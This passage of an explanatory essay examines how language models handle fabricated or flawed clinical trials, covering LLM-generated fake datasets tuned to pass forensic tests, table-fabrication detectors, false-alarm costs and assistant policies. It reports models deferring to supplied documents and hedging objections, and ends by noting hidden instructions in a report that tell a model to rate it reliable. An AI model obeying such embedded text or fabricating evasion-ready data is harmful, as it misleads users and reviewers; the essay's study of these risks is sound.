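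Most of the models objected less often when the user asked for resources. Across all seven models, 65.3% of replies to these requests contained some form of objection. The models also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than when they attributed it to a friend. Two Qwen 3.5 models showed little of this gap.

Some objections were easy to miss because the model mixed them with praise or agreement. This happened in 29.4% of all replies to students and professors, and in 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In an experiment with 300 people, such replies sometimes failed to correct the false belief. A model that calls a trial's findings "impressive, though debated" may therefore leave the user as convinced as before.

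Alharbi's test showed a similar gap for errors in research papers. Models found nearly twice as many when told to cross-check the manuscript as when asked for an ordinary review. An ordinary review already invites criticism, so the gap might be larger when a user only asks whether a treatment works.

### Four possible explanations

Developers train models to stay faithful to the documents they receive because this reduces invented answers. This training could explain why the models in MedCounterFact became more confident when given the altered trials. Mo and colleagues also had one model flag implausible evidence and pass the warning to two small models. Those two still mostly followed the trials, so failing to notice the problem does not fully explain their answers.

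Models may also defer to the user, who appears to believe the document. The scripted arguments about scans are some evidence for this. But nobody argued with the models in MedCounterFact, so deference could explain their behaviour only if giving them a trial implied that the user trusted it.

Lack of access to outside records makes it harder for a model to catch retractions and check registry dates, but a model doesn't need a database to doubt a trial of mustard gas. Access may also make little difference if the model isn't told to use it. For example, when Claude Code reviewed astrophysics papers, it didn't download any of the works they cited.

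The remaining possibility is that models don't try to check a document if it contains what they need. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested this with school mathematics problems. Each question included an invented fact that either could or couldn't be used to calculate the answer. A model asked for a total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio" replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the invented fact was instead "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model calculated $42, although the original problem gave no price.

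Four models, with 2 to 26 billion parameters, were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that a question was unanswerable when they could use the invented fact to answer it. The difference was smaller in the larger models but did not disappear. A complete trial report might have the same effect, because its results table answers the user's question, so no missing information would prompt the model to check it. Madiraju cautions that the models may simply have been cooperative, since people normally accept what a questioner tells them to assume. Nobody had told the models to rely only on the original problem.

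### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could take sound trial reports and make two altered versions of each, one with an error visible in the text, such as an impossible mean, and one that contradicts an outside source, such as the recruitment dates in the trial's registry entry. They would first ask each model to check the reports, with the registry available, and keep only the errors it found. Otherwise, a model that said nothing might have been unable to find the error.

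In the main experiment, a user would ask whether the treatment works without mentioning whether the evidence can be trusted. The researchers would then change one condition at a time.

| Change | Explanation it tests | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that it need not accept the document | Faithfulness to the document | It raises more doubts |
| Have a search tool supply the report, with no sign that the user believes it | Deference to the user | It raises more doubts |
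| Give the model access to the registry | No outside records | It raises more doubts about the dates but not the means |
| Tell the model to run the checks before answering, without telling it to report them | No attempt to check | It raises more doubts about errors it can now find |

The researchers would also need to record the model's searches and calculations to see whether it tested the mean at all. If it found the mean impossible and still recommended the treatment without a warning, it checked the data but failed to act on what it found. The changes to the instructions and the source could help to show why.

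The unaltered reports would be a control for models that object to nearly everything, as some did when Thelwall asked about "clear errors". About 60 reports in each condition would usually be enough to distinguish a model that doubts 10% of the altered trials from one that doubts 30%.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested parts of this design. It varied the user's claimed role and whether the user cited no source, one invented study or several invented authorities. It also varied whether this happened in the first message or after the model had answered. But the user asserted a false claim in every version, so the study can't separate trust in the source from deference to the user. Asking a neutral question would avoid this problem.

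Both explanations may also apply together. A model might consult the registry only if it has access to it and is told to check. Either change alone would then have little effect, so the researchers would also need to test the two together.

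## Does the task change when a model made the fabrication?

Most of the checks described so far came from cases in which a person made up the data. A language model can now produce a spreadsheet of imaginary patients in minutes. Using a model to fabricate data weakens the signs that come from human habits, but not the ones that exist because no trial took place.

### What software changes and what it leaves alone

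Favourite digits, copied rows and overly similar groups come from human habits and choices. Barnett points out that some fabricators matched their groups closely to get past peer review. Software can draw digits at random and generate new rows instead of copying them, so these signs should be less common in data it produces.

How much they fade depends on how the model produces the numbers. It may write and run a program that draws them at random, or it may write them directly as text. Numbers written as text can have regularities of their own.

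Other signs of fabrication don't depend on who or what made up the numbers. A model can't backdate a trial's registry entry, change how many patients with a rare condition a small hospital treats, or erase an author's earlier retractions. Registration doesn't prove that a trial took place, because registries rely on what investigators tell them. But a missing or late entry is equally informative whether a person or a model invented the trial.

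### The false eye trial of 2023

In November 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4 had invented a trial dataset at their request. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), they asked it to compare two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea, and specified that one should have better results. GPT-4 supplied data on 160 men and 140 women that favoured that operation. A real trial of 77 people in 2010 had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery.

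The journal *Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson, who later led the INSPECT-SR paper, and Zewen Lu to examine the data. Many of the patients' names didn't fit their recorded sex, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Eye test results before surgery also had no relationship to the results afterwards.

Matthias Wjst obtained the same dataset and listed further faults in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* No values were missing, some operations were dated at weekends, and one measure of vision had only five different values. A short, hastily written script was enough to find these faults.

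Some of these signs are stronger than others. A large number of mismatched names is hard to explain innocently. But a file may have no missing values because somebody removed the incomplete records, and weekends fall on different days in different countries. Wjst also disputed one of the *Nature* reviewers' signs. He did not expect vision before surgery to predict vision afterwards, presumably because the operation replaces the damaged cornea.

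The result is now mainly of historical interest. The team used one simple prompt, and Taloni said in an interview for Hanson's *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge* that a real forger would probably fix the faults with further prompts.

### Datasets designed to look authentic

Taloni and a larger team, which now included Wjst, tested this a year later in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco et al., 2025). They had GPT-4o generate 12 datasets for three imaginary eye studies and ran 304 tests on them, of which 103 (34%) showed signs of fabrication. The faults included mismatched names, weekend visits, wrongly calculated ages, repetitive last digits and variables with almost no correlation between them.

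They then used these findings to write detailed instructions for a customised version of the model. The 12 datasets it generated failed only 14 of 304 tests (5%), and four of the datasets passed as authentic. If each test had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging genuine data, which is a common threshold, 12 genuine datasets would have failed about 15 tests. With so few datasets, the share that would pass in a larger sample could plausibly be from 10% to 65%.

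The team judged the new datasets with the same kinds of tests it had used to improve them, so the experiment doesn't show how the datasets would have done against unfamiliar tests. The team also knew a great deal about detecting fabrication. Wilkinson told Hanson that most fraud is the work of "low-skill fabricators", who wouldn't know what to ask a model for. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2023, because newer models need less guidance.

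Researchers also generate artificial patients for legitimate purposes, such as sharing data without exposing anyone's records. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, compared GPT-4o's output with the records of 6,166 surgical patients in Seoul. When they only described the variables, half of the model's patients had diabetes and half needed a transfusion, compared with 10% and 5% of the real patients. When they supplied the real averages, spreads and percentages, 12 of 13 measures showed no significant difference from the real data, although one of the 12 was the case number.

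The exception was body mass index, which the model calculated from each patient's height and weight. Its average was slightly too high, and its standard deviation was about 5.2 instead of 3.6, judging by the published confidence intervals. Both errors would be expected if the model had generated height and weight independently. A reader without the patient records could detect this from a baseline table that gave all three measures.

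Most of the other faults would be invisible in a printed report, which doesn't list names, visit dates or individual ages. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master's Thesis* (2025), researchers thought ChatGPT's invented dataset looked internally consistent, but that a closer look at the data would show some unrealistic distributions. GRIM and statcheck wouldn't catch the fabrication either if the software had calculated the printed figures correctly. For a language model that reads only the PDF, the task is therefore little harder when the forger is software instead of a careful human, because these checks wouldn't have caught either one.

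### Looking for invented tables with TAB-AUDIT

A detector might still recognise invented results from the printed tables alone. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tried this in *TAB-AUDIT* on papers about language technology. They collected 1,012 recent papers by human researchers and had GPT-4o write 976 fake ones on similar topics, with made-up results.

Their main idea is that a model can easily imitate a table's headings but has to invent the numbers without an experiment behind them. To measure this, they use perplexity, which describes how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. They calculate it once for the table's labels with the numbers hidden, and once for the numbers alone, split into digits:

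mismatch = perplexity of the digits − perplexity of the labels

They put this difference on a logarithmic scale and take the median across all the tables in a paper. A high value means the numbers are unusual for a table with such ordinary labels.

TAB-AUDIT combines the mismatch with other features, such as the number of rows and columns, repeated values and decimal places. GPT-4o's tables were often too neat. On average, 42% of their columns rose or fell steadily from top to bottom, compared with 19% in the human papers. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on these features and set its threshold to flag about 5% of human papers.

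| Features used | Fabricated papers caught | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch alone, GPT-4o papers | 14.4% | 4.4% |
| Digit and decimal patterns alone, GPT-4o papers | 70.3% | 5.4% |
| Table shape alone, GPT-4o papers | 85.1% | 4.9% |
| All features, GPT-4o papers | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| All features, GPT-5.2 papers | 21.8% | 5.4% |

The mismatch in the first row was calculated using perplexity from GPT-2. Larger models did somewhat better, but none caught more than 21% with the mismatch alone. Table shape was far more useful, although the number of rows in a table doesn't show whether anyone ran the experiment. Much of the detector's success probably came from recognising how GPT-4o lays out a table.

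This would help explain the poor result on GPT-5.2, a newer model whose papers the classifier had not seen in training. The classifier still scored a random GPT-5.2 paper above a random human one 88% of the time, but few GPT-5.2 papers scored high enough to cross the strict threshold. If 50 of every 1,000 papers were GPT-5.2 fabrications, the classifier would catch about 11 and wrongly flag about 51 genuine papers. By December 2026, GPT-5.2 was well behind the leading models.

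The false-alarm rate may not carry over to other collections either. Huang and colleagues ran the detector on 1,469 papers from a major language technology conference, and it flagged 17 (1.2%). At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 73 even if every paper were genuine. The detector flagged fewer papers than expected here, but it could flag more than expected among trial reports, whose tables follow different conventions. Huang and colleagues describe TAB-AUDIT as a way to choose papers for manual review and say that a flag is not evidence of misconduct.

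### Recognising the writer instead of the falsehood

In the TAB-AUDIT experiment, a model generated all the fabricated tables, and all the real ones came from papers written by people. A detector could therefore do well by recognizing whether a model or a person wrote a table, even if it could not tell whether the results were true.

*MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Earlier tests of medical falsehoods paired correct answers written by people with false answers written by a model. A simple classifier that used only surface features, such as wording, could tell them apart with 80% to 88% accuracy. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers in its own style, then make a false copy of each by changing a detail. One false copy changed "with" to "without" in a statement that death was more likely in patients with head injuries. On the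 new pairs, the same kind of classifier scored between 31% and 56%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

Detectors that could use medical knowledge also performed poorly. The best, GPT-4o with no source to consult, scored 60% on a measure where guessing scores about 50%. Three annotators with biomedical training scored 53% on a sample, even with a retrieved passage to consult. Models scored as high as 91% when given the passage that the correct answer came from, but as low as 35% when given an irrelevant passage, because they relied on it.

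Kwok and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping only false answers that had fooled a model. After the annotators' disagreements were settled against the full sources, about 14% of the sampled falsehoods also turned out to be unsupported additions rather than clear errors. The test covers altered sentences, not trial data, so its scores don't predict how well a model would detect an invented trial. But its design is worth copying. A fair test of a table detector would include real results that a model had formatted and invented results that a person had typed.

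### AI-written text and invented data

Many researchers now use language models to write up real work. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of such use. The estimate is based on open-access papers, and the use may have been as slight as polishing the English.

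Signs of AI writing are too common to identify fabricated trials. Suppose that 890 of 1,000 trial reports show these signs, and that 50 of those 890 contain invented data while the other 110 reports contain none. Finding the signs in a report would raise the probability of invented data from 5% to only 5.6%. In practice, a report without the signs could also be fabricated, because a person can invent data and write the paper without AI.

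Invented references are a more specific sign, and a reader can check them. Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models, without web access, to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. The reference did not exist in 55% of all responses, and in 35% of those from the five models released in 2026. In an earlier audit, the team had found a published paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were invented. This is good evidence that nobody checked the reference list, and a reason to check the rest of the paper more carefully. It doesn't show that the patients were invented too, since an author can add careless references to real results.

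### Do published checks teach forgers?

Anyone can read INSPECT-SR, including forgers and the models they use. Wilkinson and colleagues still expect it to stop far more forgers than it helps, because many have relied on nobody suspecting that a trial might be fake, and routine checks would remove that protection. They also say it is unclear how well forgers could evade the tool, by hand or with a language model, and call for research on this.

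Mo and colleagues, in their review of research integrity tools, expect detection and evasion to develop together, making any single type of check less effective over time. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the balance between the two. The eye datasets are the best evidence for the concern, because people who knew the statistical tests produced data that passed them. This is a good reason to combine statistical checks with registry records, authors' histories and requests for original documents, which depend less on how convincing the numbers are.

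Keeping the checks secret would also cause problems. Reviewers couldn't all apply the same checks, and authors would find it hard to answer concerns about their trials without knowing what the checks were. Secrecy would do nothing about fabricated trials already in print, because they can no longer be adapted to new checks. Systematic reviews draw heavily on older trials, so a published check can remain useful for years even if new forgeries can pass it.

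## What do false alarms cost, and how many are tolerable?

Every check described so far sometimes flags a sound trial. The harm is small if a reader just spends a few minutes rechecking one number, but much greater if a reviewer drops the trial or somebody publicly accuses its authors of fraud. The tolerable number of false alarms therefore depends on what people do with a flag, and also on how common problematic trials are.

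### One detector at three base rates

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 trials, flagging 80% of the problematic ones (its sensitivity) and clearing 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). The base rates in the table roughly match three earlier figures: the quarter of pregnancy trials that a Cochrane group could not clear, the 8% of submissions that Carlisle called zombies, and the 1% he found when he had no participant records.

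| Base rate | Problematic trials | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 200 | 75 | 73% |
| 8% | 80 | 64 | 92 | 41% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | About 7% |

The detector has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in every row. At a base rate of 1%, most of its flags are wrong, because it flags 99 of the 990 sound trials and 8 of the 10 problematic ones. If each flag led to a 45-minute assessment, the median time in the user test of INSPECT-SR, finding one problematic trial would take about an hour at a base rate of 25% and ten hours at 1%.

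When problematic trials are uncommon, improving a detector's specificity does the most to make its flags reliable. At a base rate of 8%, if a detector caught every problematic trial but also flagged 10% of sound ones, 47% of the trials it flagged would be problematic. If it caught only 80% of problematic trials but flagged just 1% of sound ones, that share would be 87%.

These figures are illustrative, and no model has a measured error rate for detecting fabrication. The nearest real figure comes from human screening. Weeks and colleagues eventually accepted 281 trials in the pregnancy group's screening, but 35 of them (12%) had failed the first pass and were accepted only after their authors supplied more information. If all 281 were sound, the first pass had a specificity of at most 88%, and lower if some of the trials whose authors never replied were also sound.

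Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when a detector screens thousands of trials. *The integrity of randomized clinical trials* (Khan, Bueno-Cavanillas and Zamora, 2025), an editorial, puts the number of trials published each year in PubMed-indexed journals at 25,000 to 30,000. If 8% of them are problematic, a detector with 90% specificity would wrongly flag at least 2,300 a year.

### How false alarms build up across checks

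INSPECT-SR has 11 checks on a trial's results. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of genuine trials, independently of the others, about 20% of genuine trials would get at least one flag (1 − 0.98¹¹). At 5% per check, the share would be 43%. Keeping the share to 5% would require each check to wrongly flag fewer than one genuine trial in 200.

Real checks overlap. If a model misreads the number of participants, for example, the means, percentages and dropout figures may all look wrong. This overlap would lower the share of genuine trials with a flag to somewhere between 2% and 20%.

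Some checks raise false alarms much more than 2% of the time. *Non‐pharmacological interventions for persistent postural‐perceptual dizziness (PPPD)* describes a trial whose two groups were exactly the same size. The reviewers asked the trial's authors why, were told it was a coincidence, and kept the trial. That explanation is plausible, because assigning each of 100 people by coin toss would produce exactly equal groups 8% of the time, and many trials use allocation methods that keep the groups equal on purpose.

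Registration checks raise false alarms even more often. Of 362 trials in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a survey of journals on digestive and liver disease, 50 were unregistered and 63 were registered late, so a registration check alone would flag 31%. If those trials were genuine and the checks independent, adding registration to the other 11 checks would raise the share of trials with at least one flag from 20% to 45%.

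Requiring two flags instead of one would cut the false alarm rate from 20% to about 2%. But it would also miss a fabricated trial with only one glaring fault, such as a results table copied from another paper. It would be less effective against false alarms caused by misreadings, since one misread number can trigger two checks.

### A rule for when to flag

Let p be the probability that a trial is fabricated, H the harm that a flag would avoid if it is, and C the cost of the flag if the trial is genuine. The expected benefit of flagging is p × H and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, so flagging is worthwhile when:

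p × H > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives a threshold:

p > C / (C + H)

By the same inequality, the tolerable number of false alarms for each correct flag at the threshold is H divided by C. The costs in this table are invented to show how much that number can vary.

| Response to the trial | Cost of a false alarm, compared with the harm avoided | Respond if p is above | Tolerable false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
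| Private note to check a number | One-fiftieth | 2% | 50 per correct flag |
| Rerun the analysis without the trial | One-quarter | 20% | 4 per correct flag |
| Exclude the trial | Equal | 50% | 1 per correct flag |
| Accuse an author | 20 times as much | 95% | 1 per 20 correct flags |

A private note to the user needs little certainty because the user can settle the matter by opening the paper, and nobody else has to hear of it. Excluding a trial from a review needs more, because everyone who relies on the review loses the trial's evidence. An accusation of fabrication is harder to withdraw, and it requires evidence of what somebody did as well as evidence that the numbers are wrong.

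With these costs, a flag from the detector above would justify a private note at all three base rates. It would justify rerunning the analysis at 8% and 25%, exclusion only at 25%, and an accusation at none of the three.

The probability p also means something different in each row. For a reviewer deciding whether to pool a result, honest error is as bad as fraud, so p should be the probability that the result is unreliable for any reason. For an accusation, p has to be the probability of deliberate fabrication, which is lower. A report with an impossible standard deviation for its main outcome could therefore be well above the threshold for exclusion but far below the threshold for an accusation.

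H is also higher for a trial that supplies most of the evidence for a treatment than for one of 30 trials with similar results, so the first deserves more suspicion. A note avoids harm only if the user acts on it, so if half of users ignore it, H falls by half and the threshold rises from 2% to about 4%.

### Who pays for a false alarm

Discarding sound evidence can harm patients by making a treatment that works look unproven. If a review drops five of ten equally sized sound trials, its margin of error grows by about 40%. Reviewers may exclude trials because information is missing, even when there is no sign of fabrication. In *Intratympanic gentamicin for Ménière’s disease*, a Cochrane review of a treatment for an inner-ear disorder, only one of the included trials passed the trustworthiness screen without concerns. The others typically raised concerns because their original reports left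 out information. The reviewers had planned to exclude trials with unresolved concerns from their main analyses, which could have left them with a single trial. Kurate excluded more than half the papers it assessed, so it may be discarding sound evidence on a larger scale.

Authors can lose their reputations over a false alarm. Thirty researchers, editors, patient representatives and others agreed on the *Cairo Consensus Statement on Research Integrity of Randomised Clinical Trials* (Chien, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which gives journals and institutions a duty to protect honest trialists from harassment. The statement recommends that they support the accused and the complainant equally, and that complainants declare their conflicts of interest. It also calls for research on whether integrity tests are valid.

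Even careful complaints sometimes lead to no action. Of the 263 papers on which Shivantha and colleagues had received a decision, publishers closed 30 (11%) without action. We can't tell how many of these were false alarms, because the outcome may depend on the publisher. Wiley Blackwell closed 11 of 37 cases without action, while Taylor & Francis closed only one of 71. We also can't expect a model that screens ordinary trials to have as high a share of its concerns confirmed, because the team deliberately followed up authors whose work had already raised doubts, which made the base rate of problems high.

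False alarms would also harm researchers in some countries more than others. In *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, Pscheidl, Weber and colleagues (2025) checked 188 COVID-19 trials against the rule that trials must be registered before the first participant joins. Only 109 (58%) clearly met it.

| Where the trial took place | Clearly registered in advance |
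|---|---|
| Several countries | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| One country in Europe | 34 of 41 (83%) |
| One country in South America | 13 of 26 (50%) |
| One country in North America | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| One country in Asia | 17 of 55 (31%) |
| One country in Africa | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Part of this gap may arise because registries can take days or weeks to post an entry, and only ClinicalTrials.gov published the date investigators submitted it. For 25 of the 109 trials that passed, only the submission date showed that they had registered in time. A model that compared the posted date with the start of recruitment would have wrongly flagged all 25. A team that had used a registry without submission dates could not have shown in this way that it registered on time.

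National rules also differ. Sixteen of the 39 trials that registered late did so within 30 days of starting, which Pscheidl and colleagues say complies with US and UK regulations.

Funding and experience seem to matter too. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) compared 239 trials that had not been properly registered in advance with 239 that had. The odds of improper registration were 1.75 times as high when the corresponding author worked in Asia rather than Europe. They were one-fifth as high for trials with non-profit funding as for trials whose authors reported no funding or gave no information about it. Some researchers don't know the rule or assume that ethics approval covers it. One team tried to register in time but entered the wrong email address.

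Fabrication may also be more common in some places than in others, so differences in flagging rates aren't necessarily all due to error. Egypt accounted for 674 of the 891 papers that Shivantha and colleagues reported, although this partly reflects which authors they pursued. Honest researchers there still have to answer suspicions raised by other people's conduct.

Finally, users may learn to ignore warnings. At a base rate of 1%, the detector gives about 12 false alarms for each correct flag, so somebody who checks the first five and finds nothing wrong has a good reason to skip the sixth. None of the studies described so far measured how quickly this happens. But each false alarm lowers the value of later notes, so the allowance of 50 false alarms per correct note seems generous.

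### When all 14 trials fail

A review published in April 2026 shows that a strict rule can be justified even when the check behind it is crude. Some fertility clinics place hCG, a pregnancy hormone, in the womb shortly before transferring an embryo, and earlier reviews had found that this raised pregnancy rates. In the 2026 review, *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, reviewers found 28 reports and asked each team for its participant records.

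They received records for eight trials and accepted seven, rejecting the other because of a history of multiple retractions. Twenty-one reports came without records. Seven of these were only abstracts, and the other 14 failed the TRACT checklist, mostly over registration, sample size or the main outcome. For 15 of the 21, the authors never replied, and for another, the corresponding author had died.

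A test that every trial fails can't separate the fabricated ones from the rest. The reviewers also applied the checklist more strictly than Mol and colleagues recommend, and acknowledge that nobody has formally validated it.

The results nevertheless support their decision. In the seven trials with records, the odds ratio for pregnancy was 1.04, close to no effect. In the 17 trials without records that reported pregnancies, it was 1.87. If 30% of women would become pregnant without the hormone, these ratios correspond to about 31% and 44% with it. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.005).

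Fabrication is only one possible explanation. The smaller trials without records were more likely to report significant benefits, as one would expect if small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Investigators who chose their main outcome after seeing the data could also have exaggerated the effect. But the pooled figure of 1.87 would be misleading in every case, so a reviewer doesn't need to know which is true.

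The flagging rule leads to the same conclusion. Excluding the 14 trials did little harm, because the remaining seven had 2,244 participants and gave a fairly precise result. Keeping them could have encouraged clinics to keep selling a treatment that probably doesn't work. The same strictness would do much more harm in a field where nobody shares records, and the reviewers note that integrity checks have sometimes left no trials to analyse.

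### What misses and delays cost

Fabricated trials that go undetected can affect life-and-death decisions. *Cochrane: the unfinished symphony of research synthesis* describes a review which found that high doses of mannitol reduced deaths after head injury. Cochrane rewrote the review after an investigation could not confirm that three of its trials had taken place. The conclusions of another review, on starch solutions for critically ill patients, changed substantially once reviewers removed seven trials by one investigator. The VITALITY study found similar distortions across hundreds of reviews.

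Journals are slow to act on reported papers. Shivantha and colleagues waited a median of 38 months for a decision and received one within a year for only 13% of the papers they had reported. Of the 187 papers the team first reported in 2021, 96 still had no decision in April 2024. In 2023, a UK House of Commons committee recommended that publishers respond within two months.

The median wait was seven months at the publisher Karger and 42 months at Elsevier. None of the 46 papers in journals based in the Middle East had received a decision. The team partly blames the standard guidelines for such investigations, which set no deadlines and call for the authors' own institution to investigate despite its conflict of interest. The team suggests that journals publish an early expression of concern while they investigate.

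Other reviewers may use a suspect trial before it is retracted. The journal *BJOG* at first refused to investigate a trial of the drug sildenafil in threatened preterm labour, and retracted it 21 months after the first complaint. A later meta-analysis that favoured the drug included that trial. Khan and colleagues point out that even after a retraction, people seldom correct the reviews and guidelines that relied on the retracted trial.

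In *Responses to concerns raised about publications don’t address the concerns raised*, Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2023) reported unusual baseline data and incorrect p-values in a group of pain trials. The journals addressed none of these concerns and decided to take no action on most of them, so readers of those trials may not know about the problem.

These delays make a private warning more valuable, though no more likely to be right, because it may be the only one a reader gets for years.

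### The case for strict exclusion

Weeks and colleagues put the burden of proof on researchers. They argue that patients are harmed if a trial stays in use until somebody proves it false. Retraction offers little protection, since journals retract only about eight in every 10,000 papers, by the figure they cite. An honest team can usually answer questions about its own trial, and most of the teams that replied to Weeks and colleagues did so.

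Pscheidl and colleagues argue that unregistered trials have an unfair advantage over properly registered ones. A reviewer can catch authors switching outcomes only by comparing the paper with an earlier plan, so a trial without one can never get the worst rating for selective reporting. Registration is cheap and possible from anywhere, and they expect more researchers to register once reviews and guidelines stop citing unregistered trials.

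They add that a strict rule would lose few of the most informative trials. It would keep 73 of the 88 trials with at least 200 participants (83%), but only 15 of the 60 with fewer than 100 (25%).

Late registration can also be more than a technicality. The median delay among the late trials that Blanco and colleagues studied was 193 days, and they suggest that such delays may be a sign of poor organisation in the trial as a whole. When the journal asked, 60 of 72 teams that had registered late said they had registered in advance, though some probably misunderstood the question. Researchers openly acknowledged the problem in the papers for only 24 of the 155 improperly registered trials that later appeared in a journal, so a reader who relies on the paper alone will usually miss it.

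These are good arguments for an entry requirement that reviewers announce in advance and apply to every trial, but weaker reasons to doubt any particular trial. Pscheidl and colleagues contacted authors about 44 trials with missing or conflicting details and received replies for only 11. Seven of those 11 trials had been registered in time. Some of the other 33 probably had been too, but a strict rule would still exclude them. A forger can also meet the requirement by filling in a registry form before inventing the data.

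## What should an assistant do when a trial looks suspect?

A reviewer can announce a strict rule for handling suspect trials before reading any. Someone who uploads a single trial report to an assistant usually hasn't agreed to such a rule, and may not know that people invent trials. The assistant's developer therefore has to decide when the assistant should check a trial, how it should tell the user about a problem, and whether it may ever tell anyone else.

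### When to check

The simplest policy is for an assistant to check a trial only when asked, which also avoids giving people warnings they didn't want. But the people who would benefit most from a check are the least likely to ask for one. A systematic reviewer may know about GRIM and INSPECT-SR, while a patient reading about a new drug probably doesn't, and models seldom raise doubts on their own.

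Checking every trial would help both of them. The INSPECT-AI pilot showed that the computing costs little, so unnecessary warnings are the bigger drawback. If a fifth of sound trials raised at least one flag, a student who uploaded 20 sound trials for an essay would be warned about roughly four of them.

Checking only when the stakes are high would reduce this number, but the assistant would have to guess the stakes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an article about how the company wants its models to behave, points out that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its answer. A question about a trial of knee exercises could come from a student or from a doctor writing a guideline.

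Developers could combine these policies by deciding separately when an assistant should check a trial and when it should warn the user. An assistant could run fast checks on every trial, such as testing the means in code and looking up the registration date and any retraction notice. It would then mention a problem only if a warning might prevent more harm than a false alarm would do, so it would warn more often when the stakes were higher. Slower work, such as searching the authors' other papers, could wait until the user asked for it or the decision was obviously serious. Unpublished manuscripts need more care, because pasting their text into an outside plagiarism checker could break confidentiality.

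Nobody has tested this arrangement, but it is more promising than instructing a model to be sceptical in general, which barely helped the models in MedCounterFact tell absurd evidence from real evidence.

### VERIRAG audits papers before using them

*VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds a version of the check-everything policy into a system that retrieves papers and judges whether they support a medical claim. A language model (Llama 4 Maverick) first audits each paper against 11 checks, whereas an ordinary retrieval system treats every relevant paper as equally credible. The checks include whether the participant numbers agree between sections, how the researchers handled missing data, and whether they justified the sample size. The system skips any check that doesn't apply to the type of study.

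A paper gets 1 for each check it passes, 0.5 if the answer is uncertain and 0 if it fails, and the average is its quality score. The system then gives less weight to text that repeats what it has already retrieved:

contribution = quality × (1 − redundancy)

Let S be the total contribution of the papers that support the claim and R the total for those that contradict it. Leaving out a smoothing constant and a penalty for neutral papers, the claim's score is:

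score = S / (S + R)

The system accepts the claim if this score clears a threshold between 0.5 and 0.95. The threshold depends on how specific and testable the claim is, what standard of evidence it requires and how many papers are available.

Suppose a trial with a quality score of 0.9 supports a claim and a trial with a score of 0.5 contradicts it. If their text doesn't overlap, the claim scores 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. The checks are based on what researchers wrote about their methods, so a well-reported invented trial could outweigh a poorly reported real one.

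Mohole and colleagues tested the system on 100 claims, using a collection of 200 papers. They gave it progressively more evidence, from the first findings to something closer to a scientific consensus. The table gives the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for valid and invalid claims.

| Evidence available | VERIRAG | Best of four other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Initial findings | 0.53 | 0.40 |
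| Conflicting studies added | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Later evidence | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Latest evidence | 0.65 | 0.53 |

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the claims came from retracted papers and only about one in 21 was valid. A program that rejected every claim would have scored about 0.49. The other four systems all scored lower than that in the first two stages. VERIRAG scored higher at every stage, but its advantage over rejecting everything depends on roughly five valid claims.

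When Mohole and colleagues removed the adjustable threshold, the third-stage score fell from 0.59 to 0.22. A demanding threshold is bound to help when nearly every claim is invalid, but it might reject too much in a collection of mostly sound trials.

The system also reached some correct verdicts for weak reasons. It rejected a claim from a retracted paper on rat lungs because the paper had no calculation to justify the sample size, no account of missing data and no check for outliers, but plenty of honest papers lack all three. It also accepted a false claim because it read the text's description of a graph and couldn't examine the graph itself. To test the audits, Mohole and colleagues compared the judgements of two other language models, which agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.63) but could have made the same mistakes.

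VERIRAG's checks assess design and reporting more than trustworthiness. None of them involves looking for impossible means or consulting a registry entry. Auditing evidence before using it in an answer is sensible, but catching invented data would require different checks.

### Reporting the document and doubting it

An assistant has good reasons to stay faithful to a user's document. Somebody who asks for a summary wants to know what the paper reports, and may already know about its faults. A reviewer preparing a complaint, for example, needs the wrong numbers exactly as printed. The assistant may also be mistaken, particularly about a new treatment that its training data didn't cover. If it replaced an impossible mean with the nearest possible one without telling the user, it would hide evidence of an error.

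The argument for challenging the document is that users can't see which checks an assistant skipped. They may assume a summary without warnings means nothing was wrong, then paste it into a slide or an email where nobody sees the original paper.

An assistant can satisfy both arguments by reporting the paper's figures accurately and putting its doubts in a separate note. Published guidance mostly supports this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out rules for the company's models, gives no authority by default to instructions inside attachments, quotations and search results. A model should therefore not follow a hidden instruction in a trial report to rate the report as reliable. But this rule concerns instructions, so it doesn't settle whether the model should believe the report's numbers.

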